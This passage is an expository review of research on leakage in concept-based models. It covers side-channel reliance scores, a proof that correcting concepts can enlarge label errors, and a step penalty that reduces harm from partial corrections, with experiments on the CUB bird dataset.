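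Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately leaves shortcut learning out of the argument. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that happens to accompany the label in the training data, such as a mark left by one hospital's x-ray machine. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern as legitimate but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. That is partly fair, since a concept predictor can rely on the same mark. But a side channel lets the clue affect the label prediction directly, and the 2025 experiments suggest that this matters. On bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the species only in training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models with fixed concept vectors tended to do better when the match disappeared. They suggest that fixed vectors block information unrelated to the concepts.

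### How often the side channel decides the label

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) directly measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the current photograph and count how often the predicted label stays the same. If it stays the same for 60% of photographs, the Sidechannel Independence Score is 0.6.

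Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, so the side channel was unnecessary. A linear label predictor also uses the side channel for combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't express.

Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel. The 22-concept test doesn't include a measure of this reliance like theirs, so it can't rule this out for the hybrid. Debot and Marra also penalise differences between predictions with and without the side channel. When a linear model predicted whether a face was young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8% and shifted weight from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair.

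This score also bears on Espinosa Zarlenga's objection that claims about leakage and interpretability are often too vague to test. Researchers can test these claims if they define a prediction as interpretable to the extent that it depends only on named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a leak-free model with missing concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. But the concepts in a strict bottleneck determine the prediction, even when it is wrong, though they can't fully explain the true label when some concepts are missing.

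Incorrect human corrections do more harm to a model that relies more on its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared a CEM with a model designed to let less information bypass its concepts. On CUB, the second model gained more accuracy than the CEM from correct concept values and lost more from incorrect ones.

### A correction that turns a small error into a large one

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, argue that sufficiency and localisation do not make leakage safe. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

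η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average label loss after correcting S and R_∅ is the loss before any correction. A positive value means that the true concept values made the predictions worse. Full harm is the value of η after every concept has been corrected, and partial harm is its value when only some have been.

Their proof uses a side channel that stores the missing information in a form that depends on the predicted concept. In the wings and tails example, suppose the label is now a number, with 1 point for red wings and 10 for a long tail. The side unit is 1 if exactly one of "predicted red wings" and "long tail" is true, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor compares the side unit with the wing unit, and the tail is short if they match and long if they differ.

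Suppose a bird with red wings and a short tail has the true label 1. The concept predictor wrongly outputs black wings, and a user corrects the error.

| | Wing unit | Side unit | Inferred tail | Predicted label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | Short | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Long | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes the wings, but the side unit still reflects the old wing prediction, so the label predictor now gets the tail wrong.

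If the concept predictor is wrong about 1% of birds, correcting them all raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The side unit is only about 0.08 bits short of full sufficiency, and localisation holds exactly. Making a long tail worth more points increases the harm without limit. Verghese and colleagues prove that for any shortfall in sufficiency and any amount of harm, some example has a smaller shortfall and greater harm.

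The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that corrections can reduce species accuracy by an arbitrary amount. In this example, the model gives the wrong label for 1% of birds both before and after correction. Only the size of the error grows, and it can grow without limit because the label is a number with no fixed range.

It also doesn't refute the training method. If the side unit recorded the tail, the correction loss in this example would be zero, so training with that loss would favour this simpler code. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor also has to use the information properly. The theorem strengthens that caveat, since the label predictor here is close to the best one for uncorrected inputs.

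### Harm from partial corrections

Another limitation of the correction loss is that it covers only the case where every concept is correct. A model with 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible sets of corrected concepts. The ordinary label loss trains the model with no corrections, and the correction loss trains it with all concepts corrected. Most users will correct only a few concepts, which neither loss covers.

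Verghese and colleagues tested these intermediate states on CUB with the original labels for individual photographs. They trained hybrids with 32 unlabelled units on each of 80 sets of 50 concepts. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on the test photographs after each correction. This is a harder test of incompleteness than the one with 22 concepts, because even the true values of these noisy concepts left about 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved.

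Without the correction loss, supplying all 50 true values raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With the correction loss, it lowered the average label loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction sequences still passed through at least one harmful intermediate state.

To reduce this partial harm, they add a penalty for each step that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)).

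Here ℓ(S) is the label loss for one photograph after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. If the loss goes from 0.50 to 0.46, then to 0.49, then to 0.40, only the second step incurs a penalty, of 0.03. When a step lowers the loss, the penalty is zero regardless of how far the loss falls.

There are too many possible steps to check, so the program samples five for each batch of training photographs. It chooses at random how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are and which comes next. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor, but its gradient doesn't reach the concept predictions. Otherwise, the model could avoid the penalty by making its concept predictions worse.

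The next table shows the effect on partial harm. The middle column gives the greatest partial harm found in the 512 sequences for each model, averaged over the 80 concept sets.

| Training | Sequences with a harmful state | Greatest partial harm | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction loss | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.2% |
| Correction loss and step penalty | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.1% |

Species accuracy was 77.9% without either addition, so the extra training lowered it very little. The concepts were affected more. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with the correction loss, then fell to 0.146 when the researchers added the step penalty.

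The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem larger than it is, because a sequence counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate state. The average rise at the worst states is 0.0054, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to about 0.497. However, these losses are averaged over 2,374 test photographs, so small improvements to many predictions can hide a correction's serious harm to a few. The 512 sequences may also have missed worse states.

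Harm was somewhat more common when the concepts left more uncertainty about the species. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness went with an increase of about 0.19 standard deviations in the share of harmful sequences. In a separate experiment with artificial data, the models had only five named concepts, so Verghese and colleagues could check every possible order. Without the correction loss or the step penalty, 84% of the sequences were harmful. Adding the step penalty to the correction loss reduced the greatest partial harm by up to 99.7%, but the penalty alone was less effective than the correction loss at reducing full harm.

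Some of the partial harm on CUB may come from correcting concepts one at a time, which can briefly leave a wing marked both red and black. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments avoid many of these conflicts by correcting all the concepts in a group together. Verghese and colleagues suggest sampling more plausible states during training. They also note that they corrected concepts in random order, while people may follow a different order, such as starting with the most uncertain concept.
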